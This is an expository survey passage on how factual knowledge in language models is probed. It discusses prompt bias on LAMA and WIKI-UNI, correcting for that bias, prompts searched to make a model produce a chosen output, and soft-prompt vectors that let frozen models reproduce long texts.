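Zhong and colleagues conclude that OptiPrompt is better than earlier methods both at learning from training data and at eliciting facts from BERT. They recommend soft prompts over discrete ones when researchers have access to a model's parameters, because both kinds can exploit the training data and soft prompts do better on the hard facts. But they say it is still difficult to tell whether a given prediction comes from the training facts or from the model, and they hope future work will trace predictions to specific training examples or explain the mechanism inside the network. Two years later, Youssef and colleagues still considered it unclear whether optimized prompts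 do better because they leak new knowledge into the model.

### Measuring learning and recall separately

Researchers have since tried to put the distinction on a firmer footing, mostly by studying fine-tuning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure how much useful information a model takes from its training data. Their measure is

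EDL = Σ ℓ_i − n × L_test

where ℓ_i is the model's loss on training example i just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new ones. If the labels are random and evenly distributed, nothing the model learns helps on new examples, so the expected value is zero.

This alone would not catch the problem with LAMA. A preference for "Antarctica" helps on new facts, so it counts as useful information even though it includes no knowledge about any particular island. Donoway and colleagues expect the measure to change differently for teaching and elicitation as the training set grows, so one value isn't enough to tell the two apart.

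They also explain why a little training can improve performance a lot. If a model can already do several tasks, a single example may be enough to show which one is wanted. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. So few parameters probably can't hold much new knowledge, but they might still be enough to make one common answer more likely, which is all that a LAMA prompt needs to do for some relations.

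The clearest evidence that a model can learn to recall without learning the answers comes from facts that nobody could guess. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, invented countries and capitals and taught them to Pythia-410M, another small open model, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B", while another saw them in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies trained on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

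Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts they were tested on. The first copy scored 0.0% and the second 97.7% on "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had been trained on. The second stage was identical for both copies, so the difference must come from the first stage, which contained none of the new capitals.

The first stage helped even when its answers were wrong. Jang and colleagues paired each country with another country's capital, and accuracy on two unfamiliar forms still averaged 68.1%, compared with 1.2% after training on statements alone. They also raised the failing copy's score from 0.0% to 92.1% without further training, by adding one fixed vector to its internal state just before the answer. A vector derived from a model trained on birth years can't have contained the names of any capitals, yet it worked almost as well, at 91.0%.

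A small adjustment that carries no answers can turn complete failure into almost complete success, which is the effect early prompt researchers hoped they were seeing. The experiment can't show how often this happened on LAMA, where BERT had learned its facts from ordinary text rather than from a few repeated sentences. But it does show that a cleaner test needs training facts that give no clue to the test answers.

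## The same prompts on facts with evenly spread answers

A prompt that favors common answers has almost no advantage on a test where no answer is common. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built such a test, WIKI-UNI, in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* and ran BERT-large on it with prompts from earlier work on LAMA. With the handwritten prompts, accuracy fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. They concluded that "better" prompts score higher because they fit LAMA's answers, not because they retrieve more knowledge.

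### Balancing the answers

WIKI-UNI covers the same 41 relations as LAMA. For each relation, Cao and colleagues sampled 50,000 Wikidata facts with single-token answers and counted how often each answer occurred. They dropped every answer that occurred less often than the median and kept only the median number of facts for each of the others. If five cities occurred 900, 200, 40, 12 and 3 times as birthplaces, the test would include 40 people born in each of the first three cities and nobody born in the other two. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, roughly twice as many as LAMA.

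| Average over relations, BERT-large, handwritten prompts | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the most frequent true answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Facts covered by the five most frequent true answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Cases covered by the most frequent prediction | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| Cases covered by the five most frequent predictions | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

The true answers are spread much more evenly in WIKI-UNI than in LAMA, but BERT's predictions hardly change. The five answers it predicts most often make up 52.2% of its predictions, while any five answers together are correct for at most 7.8% of the facts, so at least 44.4% of its predictions must be wrong. The same calculation for LAMA gives a minimum of 9.9%.

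For each relation, Cao and colleagues also correlated how often BERT gave each answer on the two tests. The correlation was above 0.8 for more than half of the relations, whether the prompts were handwritten, mined by LPAQA or found by AutoPrompt. RoBERTa-large behaved similarly. Its accuracy fell from 23.65% to 13.59%, and it gave one of its five most common answers in 63.6% of the WIKI-UNI cases.

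### Predictions without a subject

To find out where these favorites come from, Cao and colleagues hid the subject, giving BERT "___ was born in ___" and recording the probabilities at the second blank. These probabilities form the prompt-only distribution, which shows the answers a prompt favors when the model has no information about the subject. On WIKI-UNI, its correlation with BERT's predictions for real subjects was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations, again for all three kinds of prompt. They describe BERT's behavior as guided guessing, in which the prompt largely determines the answer and the subject has a moderate influence.

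The correlation can't show how much BERT is guessing, however. Suppose a relation has k equally common answers, and a model knows a share K of the facts, spread evenly over those answers. For the rest, it draws an answer at random from the prompt-only distribution P₀. Each answer y then makes up this share of its predictions:

Q(y) = K/k + (1 − K) × P₀(y)

Q is P₀ multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, which leaves a correlation unchanged. The correlation between Q and P₀ is therefore exactly 1 whether the model knows 1% of the facts or 90%. A high correlation shows what the model predicts when it doesn't know the answer, but not how often that happens. Real models don't fit this formula exactly, but the same problem remains.

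### A birthplace prompt for workplaces

Cao and colleagues then asked whether prompts score higher when the answers they make most likely match the common answers in LAMA. They measured the match with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one gives less probability to answers that are common in the other.

| Relation | Prompt | Accuracy | KL divergence |
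|---|---|---|---|
| All | Handwritten | 30.36% | 12.27 |
| All | Mined (LPAQA) | 39.49% | 10.40 |
| All | Searched (AutoPrompt) | 40.36% | 10.27 |
| Work location | Handwritten: "x used to work in y" | 11.01% | 19.07 |
| Work location | Mined: "x was born in y" | 40.25% | 2.21 |
| Citizenship | Handwritten: "x is y citizen" | 0.00% | 24.67 |
| Citizenship | Mined: "x returned to y" | 43.58% | 6.32 |
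| Instance of | Handwritten: "x is a y" | 30.15% | 22.98 |
| Instance of | Mined: "x is a small y" | 52.60% | 13.98 |

Accuracy rises as the divergence falls, though three averages are not much evidence. The results for work location are striking because a prompt about where people were born gets almost four times as many workplaces right as one about where they worked. The birthplace prompt expresses a different relation, so it can't be a better way of asking about work. It could raise accuracy even if BERT had stored nothing about where people worked. Most likely, "was born in" favors the cities that are common among LAMA's workplaces. Many people also work in the city where they were born, so BERT could sometimes get the workplace right by retrieving a birthplace.

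The handwritten prompt has another weakness, though. "Used to work in" can just as well lead to "advertising" or "television" as to a city. KL divergence does not distinguish between a prompt that favors the wrong cities and one that doesn't favor cities at all. If every true answer belongs to a type T, such as cities, the divergence of the prompt-only distribution from the true answers splits into two parts:

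KL = −log P₀(T) + KL among answers of type T

P₀(T) is the total probability that the prompt gives to answers of the right type. The formula applies to the direction of KL divergence that stays finite when a prompt gives some probability to wrong answers. A prompt can reduce the first part by making clear what kind of answer is wanted, which isn't overfitting. Much of the mined citizenship prompt's improvement probably comes from this, since an adjective fits naturally after the handwritten one.

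### Examples show the type of answer

Another experiment by Cao and colleagues helps separate the two parts. They put ten example facts of the same relation, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before the handwritten prompt and made sure none contained the right answer. BERT-large's accuracy on LAMA rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. With the examples, 11.81% of the answers changed from wrong to right and 5.94% changed from right to wrong.

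They then ranked each right answer only against candidates of its own type, such as a city against other cities. After adding the examples, this rank improved for 33.05% of the facts, worsened for 31.47% and stayed the same for the rest. So the examples help BERT choose the right type of answer, but not the right entity within that type. This supports the suspicion that the airport sentence in the Rodmarton example helped only by indicating that the answer was a place.

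These results also suggest another explanation for the gains from the odd mined prompts. For work location, the examples raised the share of answers that were cities by 70.55 points and accuracy by 26.10 points, to about 37%, close to the birthplace prompt's 40.25%. For citizenship, examples raised accuracy from zero to 43.37%, almost exactly what "x returned to y" achieved. Both mined prompts may therefore help mostly by making the type of answer clear. This explanation doesn't fit "x is a small y", because examples added only 2.06 points for that relation, while the word "small" added 22.45, probably by favoring answers such as "village".

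However, giving the type can come close to giving the answer. Cao and colleagues defined a relation's type as the narrowest Wikidata category that covers more than 80% of its answers. For positions held, that category is "religious servant", which leaves few candidates besides "bishop" and similar offices.

Putting a retrieved passage of text before the prompt raised accuracy from 34.83% to 64.13% when the passage contained the answer. When it didn't, accuracy fell slightly, from 25.37% to 23.26%. The passages seem to have helped mainly by supplying answers, not by making stored facts easier for BERT to retrieve.

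### Subtracting the prompt's preference

If a prompt's preference can be measured, it can also be removed. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, did this by running the model twice, once with the subject and once with the subject hidden, and subtracting the second internal state at the blank from the first. Only a linear step separates that state from the scores of the answers, so apart from a fixed offset for each token, the method ranks answers by

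log P(y | x, t) − log P(y | hidden subject, t)

where t is the prompt and x the subject. The winner is the answer whose probability the subject raises most. With the religion prompt, BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90% before it has seen any subject. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the subject "Albanians" lowers this to 60% and raises "Muslim" from 2% to 20%. "Christian" is still the most probable answer, but "Muslim" has become ten times likelier, so it wins after the subtraction. BERT's answer for Albanians did change from "Christian" to "Muslim". For iChat, Apple's messaging program, it changed from "Intel" to "Apple". Intel was also BERT's wrong answer for DirectX in the LPAQA study, so it may simply be the default answer to "is developed by".

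Xu and colleagues allowed only candidates of the right type, which removes much of the uncertainty about what KL divergence measures. They also calculated how accurate the model would be if it always gave the answer a prompt favors most. The table shows their results for BERT-base.

| Prompts | Always the prompt's favorite, LAMA | LAMA, before → after subtraction | WIKI-UNI, before → after subtraction |
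|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 5.23% | 37.1% → 32.4% | 20.0% → 24.2% |
| LPAQA | 6.36% | 38.1% → 31.0% | 19.7% → 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 13.52% | 43.9% → 33.4% | 20.6% → 24.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 16.47% | 49.7% → 34.1% | 23.1% → 25.7% |

OptiPrompt scores 12.6 points higher than the handwritten prompts on LAMA but only 3.1 points higher on WIKI-UNI, and the subtraction reduces the WIKI-UNI lead to 1.5. On WIKI-UNI, AutoPrompt's lead almost disappears, and with BERT-large it scores below the handwritten prompts. These results strongly support Cao and colleagues' view of LPAQA and AutoPrompt. They also agree with the results from dividing LAMA into easy and hard facts, where OptiPrompt had a clear advantage on the hard facts and AutoPrompt had only a small one.

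The subtraction also shows that prompt bias can hide knowledge. With the bias removed, all four kinds of prompt score 2.6 to 4.6 points higher on WIKI-UNI. No answer is common enough there for a default guess to explain the gain, so BERT must have had some information about these subjects that the prompt's bias was overriding.

The drop on LAMA is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues think it removes an unearned advantage, since up to about 90% of the answers that AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt lost were ones the prompt already favored. But the subtraction penalizes those answers whether or not the model knows them. If a subject raises the probability of "Christian" from 90% to 95%, the ratio is only 1.06, so almost any other answer that becomes slightly more likely can overtake it. Some of the answers lost on LAMA were probably facts that BERT knew.

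Soft prompts can also be trained to avoid the bias. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) reports that, when no subject is given, AutoPrompt and P-tuning prompts spread probability less evenly across answers than handwritten prompts do. Youssef and colleagues describe its remedy as training the prompts to make all possible answers equally probable when there is no subject, and to raise the probability of the right answer when there is one.

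### Averaging over prompts

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, drew a causal diagram of a factual probe and argued that the wording of a prompt distorts comparisons between models, because each model does best with phrases that resemble its own training text. BERT-large scored from 3.90% to 65.44% on the relation for languages spoken, using prompts that meant the same thing.

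Their remedy is to average over several prompts and several names for each subject instead of using one of each. They tested it by ranking eight models on 1,000 random subsets of 20 relations. With randomly chosen prompts and names, the most common ranking appeared in 5.5% of the runs. Averaging raised this to 68.5%.

Averaging over good and bad prompts makes comparisons fairer, but it estimates how well a model does with a typical wording. Prompt search is meant to estimate how much the model knows. The study also leaves out optimized prompts, on the grounds that they add parameters and unknown correlations.

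### How much of the fall is ignorance

Some of the drop from LAMA to WIKI-UNI could come from facts BERT never learned. Because WIKI-UNI balances its answers, a small town is the answer as often as a capital, and BERT's training text probably contains less about the town's residents. The median rule removes the rarest answers, but the rest are still less familiar on average than LAMA's. The subjects may also be more obscure. Cao and colleagues took WIKI-UNI's facts directly from Wikidata, without requiring a matching Wikipedia passage as LAMA does, so some of them may not appear in BERT's training text.

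In the 2022 study, Cao and colleagues found that models scored higher on LAMA after further training on the Wikipedia passages behind it. After training on 99,000 sentences, all taken from those passages, BERT-base's score rose from 37.13% to 40.15%, and the smallest GPT-2's from 16.88% to 26.82%.

The results from Xu and colleagues also limit how much of the fall in accuracy default answers can explain. With the handwritten prompts, BERT-base's accuracy falls by 17.1 points between the two tests. Always giving the answer each prompt favors most would score only 5.23% on LAMA, so correct answers of this kind can account for less than a third of the fall. With OptiPrompt, they could account for up to 16.5 of the 26.6 points. Models can also default to the answers a prompt favors second and third, so prompt bias may contribute more in both cases.

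A rough way to compare the two tests is to subtract the bias from both scores. BERT-base then scores 8.2 points lower on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA with the handwritten prompts, 6.7 with LPAQA's, 8.7 with AutoPrompt's and 8.4 with OptiPrompt's. Before the subtraction, the gaps ranged from 17.1 to 26.6 points. The remaining gaps are similar, which makes sense because the difficulty of the facts doesn't depend on the prompt. If the subtraction removes about the right amount of bias, harder facts account for around half of the original gap with handwritten prompts and about a third with OptiPrompt's. Xu and colleagues do not make this comparison, and the subtraction doesn't remove guesses based on people's names.

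For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, more of the fall seems to come from missing knowledge. With handwritten prompts, it scores 51.9% on LAMA and 27.5% on WIKI-UNI, and the subtraction closes only about a third of the gap. But it scored 62.4% on BEAR, the multiple-choice test by Wiland and colleagues, which also has evenly spread answers and where random guessing scores 4.7%. BEAR favors well-known subjects and excludes entities whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views over several years. The two tests use different relations and formats, but Llama 2 clearly can do well when no answer is common, if the facts are familiar enough.

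BERT-large scored only 19.9% on BEAR, even though BEAR's subjects are better known. This suggests that the model stores few such facts, although bias toward certain answers could lower its score there too. Wiland and colleagues also criticize WIKI-UNI because seven of its 41 relations contain more than half of its facts. This imbalance matters less for scores averaged over relations, but it leaves some relations with rather few test facts.

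### What the subject contributes

BERT's training text offers another way to test Cao and colleagues' claim that the prompt dominates the predictions. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) counted which answer occurs most often in that text with each prompt phrase and with each subject. They then compared how often BERT predicted the most frequent answer and a closely matched alternative. Occurring most often with the phrase made BERT-base 12.42 points more likely to predict an answer, while occurring most often with the subject made it 18.54 points more likely. These estimates assume that the researchers accounted for every other influence on the prediction, but they don't support the idea that BERT mostly ignores the subject.

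The balance between the effects of the subject and the phrase varies greatly by relation. Across 25 retrained copies of BERT, the subject had an average effect of 57.64 points for "capital of", and the phrase had an effect of 0.41. For musical genre, where AutoPrompt produced "jazz", the phrase had an effect of 50.31 points. The balance also varies by model. When Elazar and colleagues trained a RoBERTa on BERT's training text, the phrase had an effect of 16.62 points and the subject 5.83.

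A model can use the subject without knowing the fact. BERT completed "Paris is not the capital of ___" with "France", as if the words in between hardly mattered. A model like this could get a birthplace right just by naming the city most often mentioned with the person. Youssef and colleagues describe a check for this problem by Dong and colleagues, which keeps the subject and changes the relation. For example, it compares the probability of "Hawaii" after "Obama was born in" and after "Obama worked in". Subtracting the prompt-only distribution would miss this error, because the bias comes from the subject.

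Elazar and colleagues argue that a good model should make an educated guess when its training text doesn't contain a fact, such as guessing an Italian birthplace for someone with an Italian name. If the text did contain the fact, guessing is a sign of poor learning.

Later researchers tried to sort individual answers by their source. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, gave GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models invented names, about which the models can't have learned any facts. The models still gave thousands of answers that stayed among their top three across at least five wordings, so consistency alone doesn't show that a model knows something. For comparison, the researchers collected correct, equally consistent answers about well-known subjects, excluding any that the name or the prompt-only distribution could explain. These recalled answers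 depended strongly on the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, while guesses and answers based on names depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt. Filtering out answers that prompt bias could explain thus helps find genuine recall, though it can't settle every case.

A newer experiment controls for both an answer's type and its initial probability. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) studied questions that open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families had answered wrongly. They gave the models the first token of either the right answer or a wrong answer of the same type and initial probability. The models continued the correct start more confidently, which neither type guidance nor a preference for common answers can easily explain.

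## Prompts searched for one chosen output

The prompt searches on LAMA had to find prompts that worked on held-out facts. Without that requirement, a researcher can choose one text and one word, then search for any prompt that makes the model produce that word next. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, did this with three open left-to-right models. Ten extra tokens were nearly always enough to produce the word that came next in a Wikipedia text, and usually enough to produce any of the 75 words to which the model gave the highest probability.

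### Reachable outputs

Bhargava and colleagues borrow their terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system into a desired state. For a text x and a limit of k tokens, a word y is a reachable output if some prompt u of at most k tokens, placed in front of x, makes y the model's most probable next token:

y = the token w with the highest P(w | u, x), for some u with |u| ≤ k

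An answer is reachable if some string of up to k tokens, placed before a fixed text, makes it the top prediction without changing the model's parameters. For the text "Dante was born in", "Florence" and "Paris" are both reachable if each has such a string.

The texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia. For each target word, the search tried prompts in order of length, up to ten tokens. For all but the shortest prompts, it used gradients to suggest token swaps, as AutoPrompt does.

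| Target word | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word that really came next | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest words | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| Any token, drawn evenly from the whole ranking | 46.43% | not tested | not tested |

The first row covers 5,000 cases for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. These scores are less surprising than they look, because the models were trained to predict the next word of such texts, and many of the targets must have been likely already.

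The second row is more relevant to factual probes. For each of 25 passages, Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Falcon-7b produce each of the 75 most likely next words. Only one word actually came next in the article, but the search succeeded for about 67 of the 75 on average. If producing a word showed that the model had stored the corresponding fact, Falcon-7b would have stored dozens of incompatible facts about the same subject.

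A LAMA score based on a separate searched prompt for each fact would therefore be almost meaningless. It would resemble the any-prompt score from the LPAQA study, but with a vast number of prompts instead of 40. The model would probably get nearly every fact right, and it would score about as well against an answer key filled with plausible but false answers.

The third row shows that "almost any output" is an exaggeration, since the search succeeded for only 286 of 616 targets. The targets were drawn evenly from the ranking of Falcon's roughly 65,000 tokens, so nearly all were words to which the model initially gave a very low probability. Where the search succeeded, the prompt length needed hardly depended on how unlikely the word had been, and some of the least likely words became the most likely with prompts of four tokens or fewer.

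This is compatible with the drop from 97% to 46% between the first and third rows, because the third experiment mostly compares very unlikely words with each other. The 75 most likely words make up only about 0.1% of the vocabulary, so fewer than one of the 616 targets should be among them. A word's initial probability seems to matter a lot near the top of the ranking and very little further down.

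### Why a failed search proves little

The search failed on 330 of the 616 target words, but some of those words may still be reachable. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of about 65,000 can form roughly 10^48 prompts, and the search tested about 26,000 ten-token prompts per target. It tested every possible prompt only at a length of one token. Bhargava and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds on the share of targets that are reachable.

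A better search would find more prompts, but unless P equals NP, no efficient method can decide in every case whether a suitable discrete prompt exists. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that this problem is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer. Anyone can quickly check a proposed prompt by running the model.

The proof starts from a logic puzzle known to be NP-complete and constructs a transformer (the type of network behind all these models) for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This worst-case result doesn't show that the 330 failures on Falcon-7b were especially hard, and a real model may be much easier to search than a network built to encode a puzzle.

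A single prompt that has to serve many questions is much more limited. Yu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers by changing only a discrete prompt of reasonable length. This is plausible because a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^5 five-token prompts but V^1000 ways to assign one-token answers to 1,000 questions, so five-token prompts can produce almost none of those assignments.

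The main reason not to apply the 97% figure to AutoPrompt is that Bhargava and colleagues could use all ten tokens to specify a single answer, whereas AutoPrompt has to use the same five tokens for every fact of a relation.

Yu and colleagues also calculate when a prompt's success on a set of examples should carry over to new ones from the same source. Roughly, there must be more examples than tokens in the prompt. AutoPrompt's searches easily met this condition, since they used up to 1,000 facts to choose five tokens. A ten-token prompt fitted to one target does not meet it. But as the "bishop" prompt showed, success on new facts isn't a sign of knowledge.

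### What the attention theorem rules out

Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs of a self-attention layer are unreachable. A transformer uses these layers to pass information between tokens. At each position, the layer computes a weighted average of vectors derived from the tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1. A prompt adds more vectors to the average, but it can't remove those that come from the text.

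Suppose a researcher wants the layer to produce a particular vector at some position in the text. The output for the text alone can be split into a part that points along the target and a part at right angles to it. To hit the target, the prompt has to cancel the sideways part. Each prompt token can contribute only a limited amount, which depends on the layer's weights, the text and the maximum size of the input vectors. If γ stands for that limit, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target when

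size of the sideways part > k × γ

As a hypothetical example, if the sideways part has size 3 and γ is 0.5, every prompt of fewer than six tokens must fail. A prompt of six or more tokens might succeed, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem rules out targets that are too far from what the text produces by itself, given the length of the prompt. It applies to exact vectors in a single layer. A language model has many layers with other operations between them, and many different final vectors lead to the same most probable word. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any of Falcon's 330 missing words is unreachable. Bhargava and colleagues describe extending it to whole models as an open problem.

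In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that GPT-style networks can produce any output vector, for almost every setting of their parameters, if the input vectors can be chosen freely. Attention alone may be unable to produce some outputs.

The difference comes from two standard components. A normalization step N rescales a layer's input to a limited size, and a skip connection adds the original input back to the result:

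g(x) = f(N(x)) + x

Here f is the attention layer or another layer. Since N(x) is limited in size, f(N(x)) is too, while x can be anything. To produce a target y, the input must satisfy x = y − f(N(x)). The right-hand side always stays within a fixed distance of y, so it maps a ball around y into itself. By a classic theorem of Brouwer's, a continuous map of that kind leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the required input. (This simplified version assumes the small constant that programmers add to the normalization to keep it continuous.)

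The proof shows that an input exists but not how to find it, and the input may look nothing like a sequence of real tokens. Discrete prompts are more limited. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that directly editing a model's internal state almost surely produces a state that no text prompt can reach.

### Whole texts in a single vector

Soft prompts can be fitted to outputs much longer than one word. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one input vector for each text so that a frozen model would reproduce the text from that vector. They used the same kind of gradient descent as for other soft prompts. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of prose. It also reproduced 792 tokens of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000.

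A simple calculation limits how much one vector could hold. If the vector has d numbers of b bits each, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the number of arbitrary tokens L that it can specify is at most

L ≤ d × b / log₂ V

Kuratov and colleagues calculate how many tokens can fit in a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers, the size used by Llama-3.2-1B. The vector has 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits. Picking one of 128,256 possible tokens takes about 16.97 bits, so the limit is about 1,931 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors are twice as long, which raises the limit to about 3,860. That model's 792 tokens of random words are about a fifth of its limit.

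In principle, prose could exceed this limit, because a model can already predict much of it and needs fewer than 16.97 bits per token. To test whether Llama was reproducing books it had memorized in training, Kuratov and colleagues compared old books, which were probably in the models' training data, with fan fiction published after October 2024, which was too recent to be. The table gives the longest texts, in tokens, that each model could reproduce.

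| Model | Books | New fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The exact ties for prose are partly an artifact, since the researchers tested only certain lengths and the next one after 1,568 was 2,048. A finer measure gives the same picture. They calculated how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed:

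information gain = H(text) − H(text given the vector)

where H is the model's total loss on the text, in bits. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gain was 4,866 bits on books, 4,769 on fan fiction and 4,541 on random words. Familiar books had almost no advantage, so the text must have come from the vector.

The vector supplied the information the model could not predict. The gain is nearly the same for all three kinds of text, but 4,500 bits cover more tokens of prose than of random words because Llama can predict more of the prose from its knowledge of English. The gain is only about 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits, so most of the theoretical capacity goes unused.

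The capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, and Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of items a transformer can memorize through a soft prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length.

These results roughly indicate how much OptiPrompt's soft prompts could have stored. Pythia-160M uses vectors of 768 numbers, like BERT-base, and a single one removed about 500 bits of uncertainty from random words. Five such vectors might hold 2,500 bits, enough to list about 170 words from BERT's vocabulary. That is probably too little to store the subjects and answers of 800 training facts, but it is ample for a relation's common answers and some clues about which names go with them. The comparison is loose because BERT is a different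 kind of network and OptiPrompt's vectors were trained to answer questions rather than recite a list.

### Reciting without help

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens when given the correct preceding tokens at every step. This is easier than generating the text from the vector alone, where one wrong token can make all the later ones wrong.

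Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Progressive Cramming* with texts of 1,568 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.96% of the tokens right when given the correct preceding tokens, but only 40% on average when it had to continue from its own output. Results varied greatly between texts, probably because a recitation either stayed correct or failed early. In runs that ended at about 99% accuracy, the mistakes were mostly in the first two tokens, so the model started a different text and never returned to the right one.

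Tarasov and colleagues then changed the training. They trained the vector until the model recited the first token of a text perfectly, then added one token at a time, training again after each, until the model could no longer recite the text perfectly within a fixed number of steps. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B recited an average of 1,438 tokens exactly, so the original claim needs only a modest correction.

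As with discrete prompts, the limit depends partly on the search method. Tarasov and colleagues kept each model and the vector's size the same, but adjusted a smaller set of coordinates instead of the vector itself. The average rose to 1,697 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 335 to 957 for SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller open model.

The model also has to decode the text from the vector, so its ability to recite a text depends on its parameters, even if they contain nothing about that text. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained the shortened model. It could recite 119 tokens from a vector with one layer and 625 with eight, compared with 774 with all 36.

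Another experiment removed the model's own output from the process. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025), Mezentsev and Oseledets trained two vectors, e and m, and gave the model the sequence

e, m, m, …, m

with one position for each token of the text. The model had to produce every token in a single pass, without seeing any of the others. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of prose and 512 tokens of random words with at least 99% accuracy. One vector was not enough, since repeating the same vector at every position failed even on texts of two tokens.

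Here the model can't continue from what it has already written, as it could in ordinary recitation, where it might need the vector only to get started and at a few difficult points. Knowledge of English still helped, since prose did better than random words, but texts the model had written itself were no easier than books or fan fiction. A follow-up, *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026), found that both vectors carry information about meaning and grammar, to different degrees.

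### Producing a sentence and asserting it

When Llama reproduces 792 tokens of random words, the output isn't a claim about anything. The same caution applies when the output is a sentence that could be true or false. Someone could train a vector to make Llama output "Dante was born in Paris", and based on the results with random words, this would almost certainly work. It would show that Llama can produce the sentence, but not what it would output if someone asked where Dante was born.

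If a model treats something as true, it should give the same answer to differently worded questions and use the fact when answering related ones. A prompt fitted to produce one exact output gives no evidence that the model does either, so that output alone is not enough to count as an assertion.

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) build a similar distinction into an earlier theory of reachable outputs. They define a meaning as a set of equivalent sentences, and treat producing a sentence as a different task from assigning it a meaning. They also argue that a model trained only to predict the next token can't assign meanings, because nothing in that training defines which whole sentences are equivalent. That seems too strong to me as a claim about what such models learn, but the distinction doesn't depend on it.

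A model may recite a text from an optimized prompt yet be unable to use the text in other ways. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) trained one vector for each of 60 passages from a blog and a university website. The average passage length in their three test sets ranged from 23 to 237 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B recited all 60 passages perfectly, but without training the model further, Sastre and Rosá could not get it to do anything else with the stored text. They suspect that fine-tuning could teach a model to answer questions from such a vector.

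Tarasov and colleagues found that the vectors also interfere with the model's normal abilities. They trained a vector on the text of each multiple-choice question, then placed it in front of the same text, so the model still had the full question in ordinary words. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Guessing would score 25% on both.

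On MMLU, a broad exam in which the model had to write its answers, accuracy fell to nearly zero and the output contained no valid answers. A random vector in the same position did little harm, so the damage came from the vector's training. When Tarasov and colleagues blocked the model's first several layers from attending to the trained vector, accuracy on HellaSwag returned to normal, but the model could no longer recite the text. They call this "brittle steering". The vector makes the model produce a particular string without giving it information it can use in other ways.

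Not every soft prompt simply forces the model's output. OptiPrompt's vectors, unlike a vector trained on one text, have to work with hundreds of different subjects, and BERT's answers do depend on which subject it is given.

A model may also fail to produce something on request even though some input can elicit it. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models from 2025 for stories with a specified level of formality, on a scale from 0 to 1. They call an output reachable from a given starting conversation if some allowed input leads to it, and controllable if it is reachable from all starting conversations or, in practice, from at least 90% of them.

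The researchers checked beforehand that some input could produce each level they requested, but after a plain request and several rounds of feedback, none of the three models could cover the full range. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Larger models did better, although a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average after a single request without examples, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random.

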